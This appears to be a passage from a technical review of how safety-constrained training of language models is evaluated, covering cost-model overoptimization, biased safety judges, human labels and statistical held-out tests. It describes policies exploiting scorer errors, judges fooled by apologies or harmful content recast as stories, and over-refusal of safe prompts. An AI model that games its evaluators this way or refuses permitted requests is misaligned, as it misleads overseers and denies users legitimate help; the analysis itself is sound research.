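A policy with a KL divergence of 4 from the reference can look safer than it is by at most 2.8σ. The divergence is easy to estimate by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. Estimating σ is harder, because it takes several human labels per response to tell a scoring error from a disagreement between reviewers.

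### Picking the luckiest checkpoint

Even if the cost model made no errors, choosing among several models using noisy measurements would favour those whose measurements happened to come out well. C-DPO saves a checkpoint of the model after each of 15 rounds and returns the one with the highest reward among those whose measured cost is within the limit. Because the method adjusts λ until the cost is close to the limit, many of the later checkpoints are likely to be near it, where a small measurement error can determine whether they pass.

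Suppose five checkpoints all have a true expected cost of 0.5, which violates a limit of zero, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. That is about the sampling error if a prompt's four responses all cost the same. Each checkpoint has a 16% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 58%. On average, a checkpoint that passes has a measured cost of −0.26, which is 0.76 below its true cost.

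Choosing the highest-reward checkpoint among those that pass makes this worse. Near the cost limit, more harmful checkpoints tend to be more helpful, so the choice favours those whose cost was most underestimated by chance.

Liu and colleagues' final test on separate prompts removes most of this bias. It does not reduce the optimization gap, because the policy has already learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes, and the cost model makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new prompts.

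Du and colleagues seem to have chosen the limit for their adaptive version by comparing test-set scores for four values. If so, their final scores on that test set have the same kind of selection bias. The risk is smaller for SafeDPO because Kim and colleagues found a low violation rate at every safety margin they tried from 0 to 20, so picking the best-scoring margin would have made little difference.

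### Experiments with a second scorer

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized policies against a smaller model, the smaller model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods, although these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Both studies concerned the general quality of responses, not safety.

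Kim and colleagues provide a more recent comparison that includes safety scores. Their Safe RLHF policy, trained with models much like v1.0, had the lowest average cost under v1.0. Its helpfulness under the matching reward model was 10, compared with 1.3 for SafeDPO, on a scale from 0 for the lowest-scoring model to 10 for the highest. This advantage disappeared under the unified scorers and GPT-4. They call the result direct evidence of overoptimization towards one evaluator.

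Their figures make it possible to estimate the effect on cost. Four models in the study trained without a cost model: SafeDPO and the three DPO variants. Their average costs under the two scorers lie almost exactly on a line:

$$\text{v1.0 average}\;\approx\;1.36\times\text{unified average}+0.39$$

No model is more than about 0.12 away from the line. Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO has the lowest average cost under the unified scorer, at −5.92. Safe RLHF's average under that scorer must therefore be higher, so the line predicts a v1.0 average no lower than about −7.7. Its actual v1.0 average is −11.82, at least 4 units lower. This is good evidence that a cost model much like the one used to train a policy scores that policy's cost too low, although it comes from only one Safe RLHF run.

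The count of unsafe responses doesn't have the same problem. For Safe RLHF, v1.0's count was close to the human count and, if anything, slightly too high. Training seems to have pushed the scores of already safe responses further down, which lowers the average without hiding violations. This suggests that using the same cost model is safer for checking a limit on the violation rate than for checking a limit on average cost.

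The evidence for overoptimization is stronger for helpfulness. People found 49.7% of Safe RLHF's responses helpful and 49.9% of SafeDPO's, which is hard to reconcile with their scores of 10 and 1.3. Kim and colleagues note that their annotators defined helpfulness differently from the training data. That explains why people rated the supervised model highest, at 86.8%, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gap in scores between Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, which both give mostly safe responses.

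Safe RLHF is a harder case than the offline methods because reinforcement learning scores the policy's new responses throughout training and can exploit an error in the cost model as soon as the policy finds it. The evidence that the offline methods overoptimize against the cost model is only suggestive. The margins that Huang and colleagues' MoCAN models nearly met under v1.0 spanned 6.8 units. In Kim and colleagues' retraining of MoCAN, the average cost under the unified scorer fell by only 1.40 between the lowest λ and the highest, which is about 1.9 units of v1.0 when converted using the line. Overoptimization would produce this smaller difference, but so would a retraining that didn't reproduce the original models, or a narrower range of λ.

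Du and colleagues' figures conflict with their own description of the results, so they are poor evidence of overoptimization. When the unified cost model set λ, the v1.0 cost and reward at their preferred limit were both much worse than with a fixed λ of 3. But they also say that this adaptive version clearly outperforms P-SACPO on the same test set under the same scorers, and that the fixed versions are only comparable to P-SACPO. Overoptimization would be surprising with this method anyway, because the cost model sets only the single number λ. It doesn't label any training pairs, so its scoring errors have much less opportunity to favour particular responses.

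### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to *test with a second cost model*. If $e_1$ is the training scorer's error and $e_2$ the second scorer's, both normal, the calculation above generalizes to

$$\text{remaining gap}=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_1,e_2)$$

If the errors are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the gap disappears. If the same scorer is used for training and evaluation, the covariance is σ² and the whole gap remains. Suppose λ/β is 4, both errors have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.7. The second scorer's average will then be 1.2 units higher than the first's, and the true average will be another 2.8 units higher. Disagreement between the scorers is therefore a warning sign, but they may agree only because they have the same errors.

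The second model needs labels from different annotators on different responses, and preferably a different underlying language model, for the correlation to be low. The v1.0 and unified models come from the same project, so their errors are probably correlated. A developer can allow for their different scales by fitting a line to their scores on policies that neither model helped to train, as in the Safe RLHF example, or by comparing violation rates instead.

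An *ensemble* averages the scores of several cost models during training. If the errors of $k$ models each have variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is $\sigma^2(\rho+(1-\rho)/k)$. With a correlation of 0.7, five models would reduce a gap of 4 to about 3.0, and even an unlimited number would leave 2.8. With a correlation of 0.3, five models would reduce the same gap to about 1.8. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of errors but don't eliminate it, because the members often make the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when only their fine-tuning differed.

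Evaluating on fresh prompts corrects for selecting a checkpoint that scored well by chance, and it takes little extra work, so it is almost always worth doing. It doesn't remove the optimization gap, which depends on the policy and the cost model rather than on a particular sample of prompts.

A developer can also *train for a stricter limit* than the policy must meet. Du and colleagues list a training limit of −3 for Beaver-v3, a later Safe RLHF model. A stricter limit requires a larger λ, which lowers the true cost less than the measured cost and so widens the gap between them. If a quarter of the variance in scores is error, lowering the measured average by 4 lowers the true average by 3. This works as long as most of the variation in scores is real, but it makes the policy less helpful.

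The remaining option is to *update the cost model* with human labels on the new policy's responses. These labels cover the responses that training has made more likely, including the ones the old cost model got wrong, so the update can correct those errors. Safe RLHF did this over several rounds. In Du and colleagues' tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver-v3 outperformed all the offline methods with a fixed λ, according to both v1.0 and GPT-4. It also used reinforcement learning and far more computation, so the result doesn't show how much the updated cost models contributed.

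If the developer then retrains the policy, the new policy can exploit any errors left in the updated cost model, so its responses need new labels. The developer has to keep some of those labels out of the cost model's training data, because the cost model will probably look more accurate on responses it was trained on than on others.

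## Model judges and human reviewers

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a cost model can have people or a language model judge the new policy's responses. Developers can afford to run a model judge on every candidate policy. But the constraint is about what people consider harmful, so a model's verdicts are useful only to the extent that they match human judgments.

A *pairwise judge* compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the safer one, and its verdicts over many prompts give a win rate. A *labelling judge* marks each response as safe or unsafe on its own, which gives a violation rate. A developer can check a violation rate against a limit, but not a win rate, because a win rate only measures how a policy did relative to one opponent.

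### SACPO's win rates

Wachi and colleagues used GPT-4 as a pairwise judge. It scored the tested model's response and the supervised model's response for safety, each from 0 to 10, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. The safety test used 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF study, and the helpfulness test used 129 benign prompts from AlpacaEval, a public collection of test instructions.

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Safety win rate |
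|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO for safety only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| P-SACPO, 75% safety-trained weights | 76.4% | 76.8% |

A smaller β/λ puts more weight on safety. With β/λ at 0.025, SACPO and P-SACPO had higher win rates than Safe RLHF for both qualities.

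To test whether these differences were reliable, Wachi and colleagues had GPT-4 score every response three times. The safety win rates in the table varied by less than a point, which they take as statistical support for their claims. But repeated scoring measures only how consistent GPT-4 is. Using different prompts would change the results much more, because a win rate near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points with only 83 prompts. SACPO's 11-point lead over Safe RLHF is about 1.7 standard errors if the two results are independent. The evidence for the lead is probably slightly stronger than that, since both models answered the same prompts. The last two SACPO rows differ by the equivalent of one prompt.

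These results are decent evidence that SACPO makes the supervised model safer, but they don't show that it meets a cost limit. If training lowers the cost of every response from 12 to 8, the new model wins every comparison, but its average cost of 8 may still exceed the limit. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse a response is. Suppose the supervised model's responses all have a cost of 1, and training lowers 80% of them to −1 but raises the rest to 20. The new model wins 80% of the comparisons, about as many as SACPO's safest versions, but its average cost rises from 1 to 3.2.

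Kim and colleagues later tested the released SACPO model and reported some of the missing figures. On 798 PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the unified cost model gave SACPO's responses an average cost of −4.34, which meets a limit of zero, but scored 10.4% of them above zero. GPT-4, used as a judge, labelled 3.9% unsafe. Kim and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which resemble unsafe requests. GPT-5.1 labelled 14% of SACPO's responses to the unsafe prompts as unsafe. Whether the model meets a 5% violation limit therefore depends on the prompts and the judge, and its win rate of around 80% doesn't show which result to use.

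### Helpfulness scores that reward refusal

The Safe RLHF study used the same red-team prompts to judge both safety and helpfulness. In early experiments, Wachi and colleagues noticed that this inflated the helpfulness scores of safe models. GPT-4 rated the model trained only for safety, and Beaver-v2 from the Safe RLHF project, as more helpful than Wachi and colleagues did, so they tested helpfulness on benign prompts instead.

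Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is large. Of eight models compared on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4 gave the supervised model the lowest average helpfulness score, 4.25 out of 10, and SafeDPO the highest, 8.14. Human annotators had put the supervised model far ahead of SafeDPO. In one example, a user asks for the best scams to take people's money. GPT-4 gave a list of eight working scams a helpfulness score of 1 or 2, and gave a response that declined and suggested legal ways to earn money a score between 8 and 10.

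The two sets of verdicts were given under different instructions. Kim and colleagues told their annotators to ignore morality when judging helpfulness, so a response that explains how to abuse a pet counts as both helpful and harmful. Annotators for the original dataset often labelled such a response as less helpful. Either definition is defensible, but under the second, harmfulness also lowers the reward. A test that uses the second definition will tend to show that safety training reduces helpfulness only slightly, because refusing a harmful request already counts as helpful.

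Kim and colleagues tried to separate helpfulness from safety by comparing helpfulness only where both responses were safe. GPT-5.1 rated SafeDPO more helpful than the model trained with DPO for helpfulness in 84.5% of comparisons across all prompts, but in 62.1% of comparisons where both responses were safe. SafeDPO may still be more helpful, although restricting the comparison to safe pairs also changes which prompts are included.

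Benign prompts avoid the problem and can reveal unnecessary refusals that red-team prompts miss. SafeDPO wholly or partly refused 12.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 2.4% for SACPO. GPT-5.1 rated none of SafeDPO's responses to the unsafe prompts as harmful.

### How the judge's instructions change the result

A win rate also depends on the instructions given to the judge. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the safety of several models with that of the supervised model, using three sets of instructions. With the first set, GPT-4 scored each response separately, and the scores were then compared. With the other two, it was given both responses at once.

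| SafeDPO against the supervised model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored separately | 48.8% | 48.1% | 3.1% |
| Scored together, instructions from Safe RLHF | 90.0% | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| Scored together, instructions from Huang and colleagues | 87.5% | 10.4% | 2.1% |

The number of losses barely changes, but the wins nearly double because a judge that sees both responses finds a difference between them where separate scores are equal. If both responses are safe, that difference is irrelevant to a limit on violations. The choice of instructions also affects comparisons between methods. SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF in wins is 3 points with the first set of instructions, 5 with the second and 19 with the third.

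The instructions used for SACPO mix helpfulness with safety even in the safety score. Under these instructions, GPT-4 should favour responses that follow the user's instructions, and a response that is already harmless should also include helpful information. The more informative of two safe responses may therefore be judged safer.

### How often safety judges are wrong

Pairwise judges can react to features unrelated to harm. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses that people had labelled. In one test, they paired each response with a copy that had an apology and a claim to be unable to answer added at the start. A good judge should call every pair a tie. The apologetic copy had a net win rate of 97% with GPT-4 Turbo and 83% with GPT-4o. With Command R, the original had a net win rate of 49%, while Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

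The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, which added the apology to all of one model's responses and compared them with another model's. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apology raised that model's win rate by 15 points. Swapping the order of the two responses moved the win rate by up to 29 points, depending on the judge. A developer can largely remove the order effect by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results, but the apology effect is harder to remove. Safety training tends to teach a model to apologise, so the bias will usually favour the newly trained model over the supervised one. A shift of 15 points could account for all of SACPO's safety lead over the supervised model at β/λ = 0.1, but not at 0.025.

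Panels of judges agreed better with people than single judges did and were less sensitive to features such as an opening apology, but even the best panels were still affected. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with people weren't reliably less sensitive to these features. If most of the safe responses in a test begin with an apology, a judge can match the human labels by favoring apologies rather than by assessing safety.

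*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured labelling judges' errors against the majority vote of three people. It tested four safety classifiers on 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses from an existing test set, then on versions of the same responses that a language model had rewritten as stories. Human annotators relabelled the rewritten versions and agreed with all the original labels, so any change in a judge's verdicts came from the style.

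| Judge | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses missed, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |

Each group has 50 responses, so a single error changes a percentage by 2 points, and small differences mean little. The increase from 12% to 36% is 12 more misses, which is hard to attribute to chance. If a policy learned to present harmful content as fiction, three of these judges would rate it as much safer even though its safety had not improved.

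WildGuard's overall accuracy was 93%, but a judge with its error rates would greatly overestimate a low violation rate. If a policy's true rate were 3%, the judge would correctly flag 2.9% of all responses and wrongly flag another 11.6%. The measured rate would be 14.6%, and about four in five flags would be false alarms.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what the safe responses look like. A plain refusal is presumably easier to recognise than a response that engages with a harmful request but stops short of helping. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined the difficult extreme, using 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models (two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B) to 100 harmful requests, most of them disguised or altered to get past the models' training. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had already flagged as harmful,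 and found 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

Safety judges may still be useful in ordinary tests despite that result. StrongREJECT had flagged every response in the sample, so the sample has many cases that are likely to confuse another judge and leaves out the many plain refusals that judges get right. It also leaves out any unsafe responses that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't show how many violations StrongREJECT overlooks. The result does show that a judge's accuracy on its developers' test set may not carry over to a new model or a new kind of prompt.

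### What human reviewers agree on

Josef Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF study used both people and GPT-4 to compare its models. From the Alpaca-7B starting model to Beaver-v3, harmlessness rose by about 238 Elo points (a rating scale borrowed from chess) according to people and 268 according to GPT-4. Those gains correspond to win rates of 80% and 82% for Beaver-v3. Helpfulness rose by 364 points according to people and 245 according to GPT-4, or win rates of 89% and 80%. People and GPT-4 therefore agreed closely on the overall improvement in safety, but less closely on helpfulness.

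Crowdworkers in the same study labeled individual responses, and they called 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. These rates are much more useful than the Elo scores for checking a constraint, because a developer can compare them with a limit.

Safety labels on single responses seem to be more reliable than comparisons between two responses. Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2023), who built BeaverTails, report that annotators agreed about 82% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only about 61% of the time on which of two responses was more harmful. In the Safe RLHF project, which produced PKU-SafeRLHF, agreement on comparisons was about 67% for harmlessness and 69% for helpfulness. It fell to 62% when annotators had to combine both qualities into one preference. Random choices between two responses would agree half the time.

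An agreement rate of 82% would be a serious problem if annotators disagreed equally often about every kind of response. Two annotators would agree at that rate if each independently departed from the consensus about 10% of the time, and a policy with a true violation rate of 3% would then get "unsafe" labels on about 12% of its responses. The much lower figures for Beaver-v3 and SafeDPO suggest that people rarely disagree about clear refusals and mostly disagree about borderline responses.

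For these borderline responses, whether there is a violation depends on the rule for combining labels. The human rate of 5.7% that Kim and colleagues report for SafeDPO isn't a possible share of 200 responses, so it is probably an average over the five annotators' 1,000 separate labels, of which 57 would be "unsafe". Depending on how those 57 labels fell, the same data allow very different violation rates:

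| A response is a violation if | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| at least one annotator calls it unsafe | 6% | 28.5% |
| at least three of five call it unsafe | 0% | 9.5% |
| all five call it unsafe | 0% | 5.5% |

If reviewers behave as Du and colleagues assume, a positive cost means that a majority would call the response unsafe, so the middle rule is the natural choice when the cost limit is zero. A developer who worries about rare, severe harm might prefer the first rule. Publishing the number of "unsafe" labels for each response would let readers apply either rule.

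The measured rate of harmful responses also depends on the reviewers' instructions. For PKU-SafeRLHF, a response counted as harmless only if it was neutral with respect to 14 categories of risk. Annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated responses from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful, which included partial compliance with heavy caveats. They judged whether the model had tried to comply, so malicious code that wouldn't run still counted. A safety limit on actual damage would need a narrower definition of harm, which would give a lower rate.

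Some responses are hard to label as simply safe or harmful. For an audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of its authors labelled 240 responses as safe, ambiguous or harmful. After they settled their disagreements, only 132 were labelled safe or harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those (78%) and Llama-Guard on 102 (77%). The audit deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the share of ambiguous responses and the judges' error rates are probably both higher than in a random sample.

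### Cost model, GPT-4 and people compared

None of the papers on offline constrained training reports how often its cost model, its model judge and people agree on individual responses. Kim and colleagues come closest. They scored the same responses with both the unified cost model and GPT-4, and had people label a separate sample from three of the models. The table shows the share of responses each rated unsafe.

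| Model | Cost model | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 54.5% | 47.0% | 57.0% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 62.4% | 56.6% | not tested |
| DPO for harmlessness | 24.3% | 16.2% | not tested |
| Safe RLHF | 11.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| SACPO | 10.4% | 3.9% | not tested |
| SafeDPO | 3.1% | 0.0% | 5.7% |

All three evaluations rated the supervised model far less safe than the safety-trained ones. For each of the six models, GPT-4's rate of unsafe responses was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than the cost model's. That difference hardly matters when the unsafe rate is 50%, but it is larger than most plausible limits on that rate.

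The totals also show the minimum number of responses on which the two models' labels differ. For SafeDPO, the cost model scored 25 of 798 responses above zero and GPT-4 rated none unsafe, so the labels differ on those 25. For Safe RLHF, the cost model flagged 88 responses and GPT-4 flagged 27, so the labels differ on at least 61. The number could be higher because some of GPT-4's 27 may not be among the cost model's 88.

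GPT-4 looks too lenient here. Even if the human figure for SafeDPO is three points too high, about 20 of the 798 responses would be unsafe, and GPT-4 flagged none of them. Most of the "unsafe" labels may have been minority opinions, in which case the majority of reviewers might have agreed with GPT-4. Another possibility is that the cutoff was too low. GPT-4 scored each response from 0 to 10, and a score above 5 counted as safe. A stricter cutoff would have flagged more responses, but it is hard to choose the right one without human labels on the same text.

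### Correcting a judge with human labels

If people label a sample of responses that the judge has also labelled, a developer can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, which is $t$ in the earlier formula for a cost model's measured rate. *Specificity*, written $s$, is the share of safe responses that the judge doesn't flag, or $1-a$ in that formula. With $f$ for the share of responses flagged, solving the formula for the true violation rate $p$ gives

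$$p=\frac{f+s-1}{t+s-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges in the same way. If a judge flags 3% of a policy's responses, the corrected rate is:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected violation rate |
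|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.5% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 3.8% |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 2.1% |

If the judge's sensitivity is 0.80, the policy meets a 2% limit at a specificity of 0.98 but violates it at 0.99. Specificity matters this much because nearly all the responses are safe, so wrongly flagging one in every hundred safe responses adds almost one percentage point to the measured rate, about half the limit.

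Measuring specificity this precisely requires many labels. If people label 200 safe responses and the judge's specificity is 0.98, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. That range is wide enough to include every row in the table with a sensitivity of 0.80, except perhaps the extremes. Reducing the margin to half a point requires about 3,000 labeled safe responses.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction for a different purpose. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews as similar or not. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To get a confidence interval, the study bootstrapped the 82 reviewed papers over 10,000 rounds, drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity in each round to reflect their uncertainty. A safety test could do the same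 with prompts in place of papers. But a calibration sample of this size would be too small for a rare violation. With these error rates and 3% of responses flagged, the formula gives a slightly negative violation rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample. It also gives a strategy for allocating the labels to shorten the interval. For a policy with few violations, most of the labels should probably go to safe responses, because errors in estimating the judge's specificity contribute most of the error in the estimated violation rate.

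A cruder correction takes the share of responses that the judge flags and multiplies it by the judge's *precision*, the fraction of its flags that people confirm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses this method to reduce inflated success rates for attacks. The method needs labels only on flagged responses, but it removes false alarms without adding back the violations that the judge missed. In a check against a safety limit, the result is therefore only a lower bound on the true violation rate.

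### Labels from one model applied to another

Because a safety-trained policy rarely produces unsafe responses, evaluators can instead measure the judge's error rates on the supervised model, which produces many, and reuse those rates for the policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this approach. It is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is actually good or bad, and not on which model wrote it.

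Fiedler tested the assumption with multiple-choice questions, where the right answers are known. Fiedler measured a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was about the same for two models' answers to maths questions, at 0.64 and 0.67. For biology questions, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. A second judge, Mistral Large, showed a similar gap in biology. In one case, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

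J is also the denominator of the correction formula, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by 1/J. Good safety judges have a J well above 0.5, which limits this effect, but when violations are rare, the error in the numerator can be enough to distort the estimate. Suppose a judge has a specificity of 0.98 on the supervised model's safe responses, many of which are borderline, and 0.995 on the new policy's clearer refusals. If it flags 3% of the new policy's responses and has a sensitivity of 0.80, the true violation rate is 3.1%. Using the supervised model's specificity gives 1.3%, so a policy that violates a 2% limit appears to meet it. Safety training plausibly makes safe responses easier to recognise, in which case underestimating the violation rate would be the more likely error.

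Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the error rates are the same, particularly if the sample is small. The check also requires human labels on the new policy's responses, so the model judge saves less human work.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label some of the new policy's responses anyway, there is a more general way to use them. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. Suppose people and the judge have both labelled $n$ randomly chosen responses, and the judge alone has labelled many more. The estimate of the violation rate is

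$$\hat p=\bar y_{n}+\omega\,\big(\hat f_{\text{all}}-\hat f_{n}\big)$$

Here $\bar y_n$ is the share of the $n$ responses that people called unsafe, $\hat f_n$ is the share of the same responses that the judge flagged, and $\hat f_{\text{all}}$ is the share of the large set that it flagged. The weight $\omega$ determines how much the judge's flags affect the estimate.

Suppose human reviewers label 24 of 1,000 responses unsafe. The judge flags 3.2% of the same responses but only 3.0% of another 10,000. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious responses than usual, so the estimated unsafe rate should come down a little. With $\omega=1$, it falls from 2.4% to 2.2%.

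The judge's bias cancels because it affects both of the judge's averages equally. The method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It works for scores as well as yes-or-no labels, so a developer could replace the judge with a cost model to estimate an expected cost. With $\omega=1$, the method is the doubly robust estimate with every weight equal to 1. The weights can all equal 1 because all the responses come from the policy being tested.

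A later version called PPI++ chooses $\omega$ to minimize the variance. If the judge is uninformative, $\omega$ will be close to zero and the estimate will rely almost entirely on the human labels. The gain depends on how well the judge's flags correlate with human labels. For a true rate of 2.5%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 would make an estimate from 1,000 human labels as precise as one from about 2,100 human labels alone, provided the judge also labels a very large number of other responses. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates from the test by Eiras and colleagues, the equivalent would be only about 1,060 labels.

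Fiedler simulated comparisons of two models and found that 95% confidence intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, even when the judge was poor. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which assumed the same judge error rates for both models, did worse as the judge's quality differed more between them. Eventually its estimates were further from the truth than the uncorrected ones.

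The guarantee holds only if the labelled responses are a random sample of what the tested policy writes for the prompts in question. If reviewers see only the responses that the judge flagged, the labels will leave out every violation that it missed. If the labels come from an earlier version of the policy, they will measure the judge's error rates on that version, which may differ from its error rates on the tested one.

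## Held-out tests that pass or reject a model

A random sample of labelled responses gives an estimated violation rate and a margin of error, but someone still has to decide whether the model is acceptable. If developers decide after seeing the result, they may be tempted to excuse a model that took weeks to train and is only just over the limit. A held-out test sets the decision rule in advance, so that a model over the limit has only a small, stated chance of passing.

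Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, set out this idea for machine learning in general. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm produces from it, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, where any value above zero is a violation. For a limit on expected cost, $g$ is the expected cost minus the limit. The user chooses $\delta$, the largest acceptable probability that $a(D)$ violates the constraint.

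The usual Seldonian design has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into a candidate set and a safety set.
2. Train a candidate model on the candidate set only.
3. Use the safety set to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound meets the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The split is necessary because training and selection favour models that look safe on the data they use. The safety set is not used to choose the candidate, so the candidate's average cost on that set is an unbiased estimate of its expected cost.

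"No solution found" counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returns a model satisfies the definition for every $\delta$. Whether this is safe in practice depends on the fallback, which is whatever gets used instead. Thomas and colleagues simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, where the fallback is the patient's current treatment. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often returned treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. The fallback is worse for a developer who rejects a safety-trained language model, because the supervised model from which training started is usually more harmful than the rejected one. Rejecting the candidate protects users only if the developer doesn't release the supervised model instead.

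### The test in HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied the design to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). Their method, HC-RLHF, trains its candidate with reinforcement learning, so it isn't offline. But the final test needs only the finished model's responses to held-out prompts, so a developer could run it unchanged on a model trained with C-DPO, SACPO or SafeDPO.

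The candidate answers $m$ held-out prompts, and a learned cost model scores the responses. If the scores have mean $\bar Z$ and standard deviation $s$, the upper confidence bound is

$$U_t=\bar Z+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

The factor $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for $\delta=0.1$ and a large sample. HC-RLHF returns the candidate if $U_t$ is no higher than the cost limit $\tau$. (The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero whatever $\tau$ is, but the definition of a violation implies subtracting $\tau$ first.)

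The t-based bound is exact only if the average cost follows a normal distribution. Normality is a good approximation for large samples, but it can fail badly when a few extreme costs dominate the average. Suppose 99.7% of a policy's responses cost −0.1 and the other 0.3% cost 40, so the expected cost is about +0.02. A sample of 200 responses has a 55% chance of containing no high-cost responses. The standard deviation is then zero and the bound is −0.1, so the policy wrongly passes a limit of zero, although $\delta$ is supposed to keep the chance of such errors to 10%. A sample of 4,000 would contain about 12 high-cost responses, which largely removes the problem.

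Chittepu and colleagues also describe an alternative that doesn't need a normal distribution. If every cost lies between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

$$U_H=\bar Z+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Hoeffding's bound is valid for any sample size, but it is usually much wider than the t-based bound because it ignores the observed spread. C-DPO's preferred model had a mean cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. If those figures came from 4,000 independent responses, the t-based bound at $\delta=0.1$ would be −0.24, and the model would meet a limit of zero. If costs could range from −40 to 40, Hoeffding's bound would be +0.78, and the same model would fail.

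HC-RLHF returns a violating model only if the candidate's true expected cost is above the limit and the computed bound is not. In that case the bound is below the true cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This guarantee holds regardless of how training produced the candidate, provided the developer settles on the candidate before looking at its responses to the held-out prompts.

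The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad model, but it doesn't limit the share of returned models that are bad. Suppose 95 of 100 candidates are just over the limit and five are well within it. With $\delta=0.1$, about 9.5 of the bad ones pass on average. If four of the good ones also pass, about 70% of the models that pass are bad. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) gives the same warning about a related test for control tasks, where the share of passes that are wrong can exceed $\delta$ when passing is rare. A pass is therefore more convincing when the training method usually produces safe models.

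### HC-RLHF's experiments

To check HC-RLHF's guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with resampled training sets of 1,000 examples, a cost limit of zero and $\delta=0.1$. They measured each returned model's cost on a large held-out dataset, and none of the 30 exceeded the limit.

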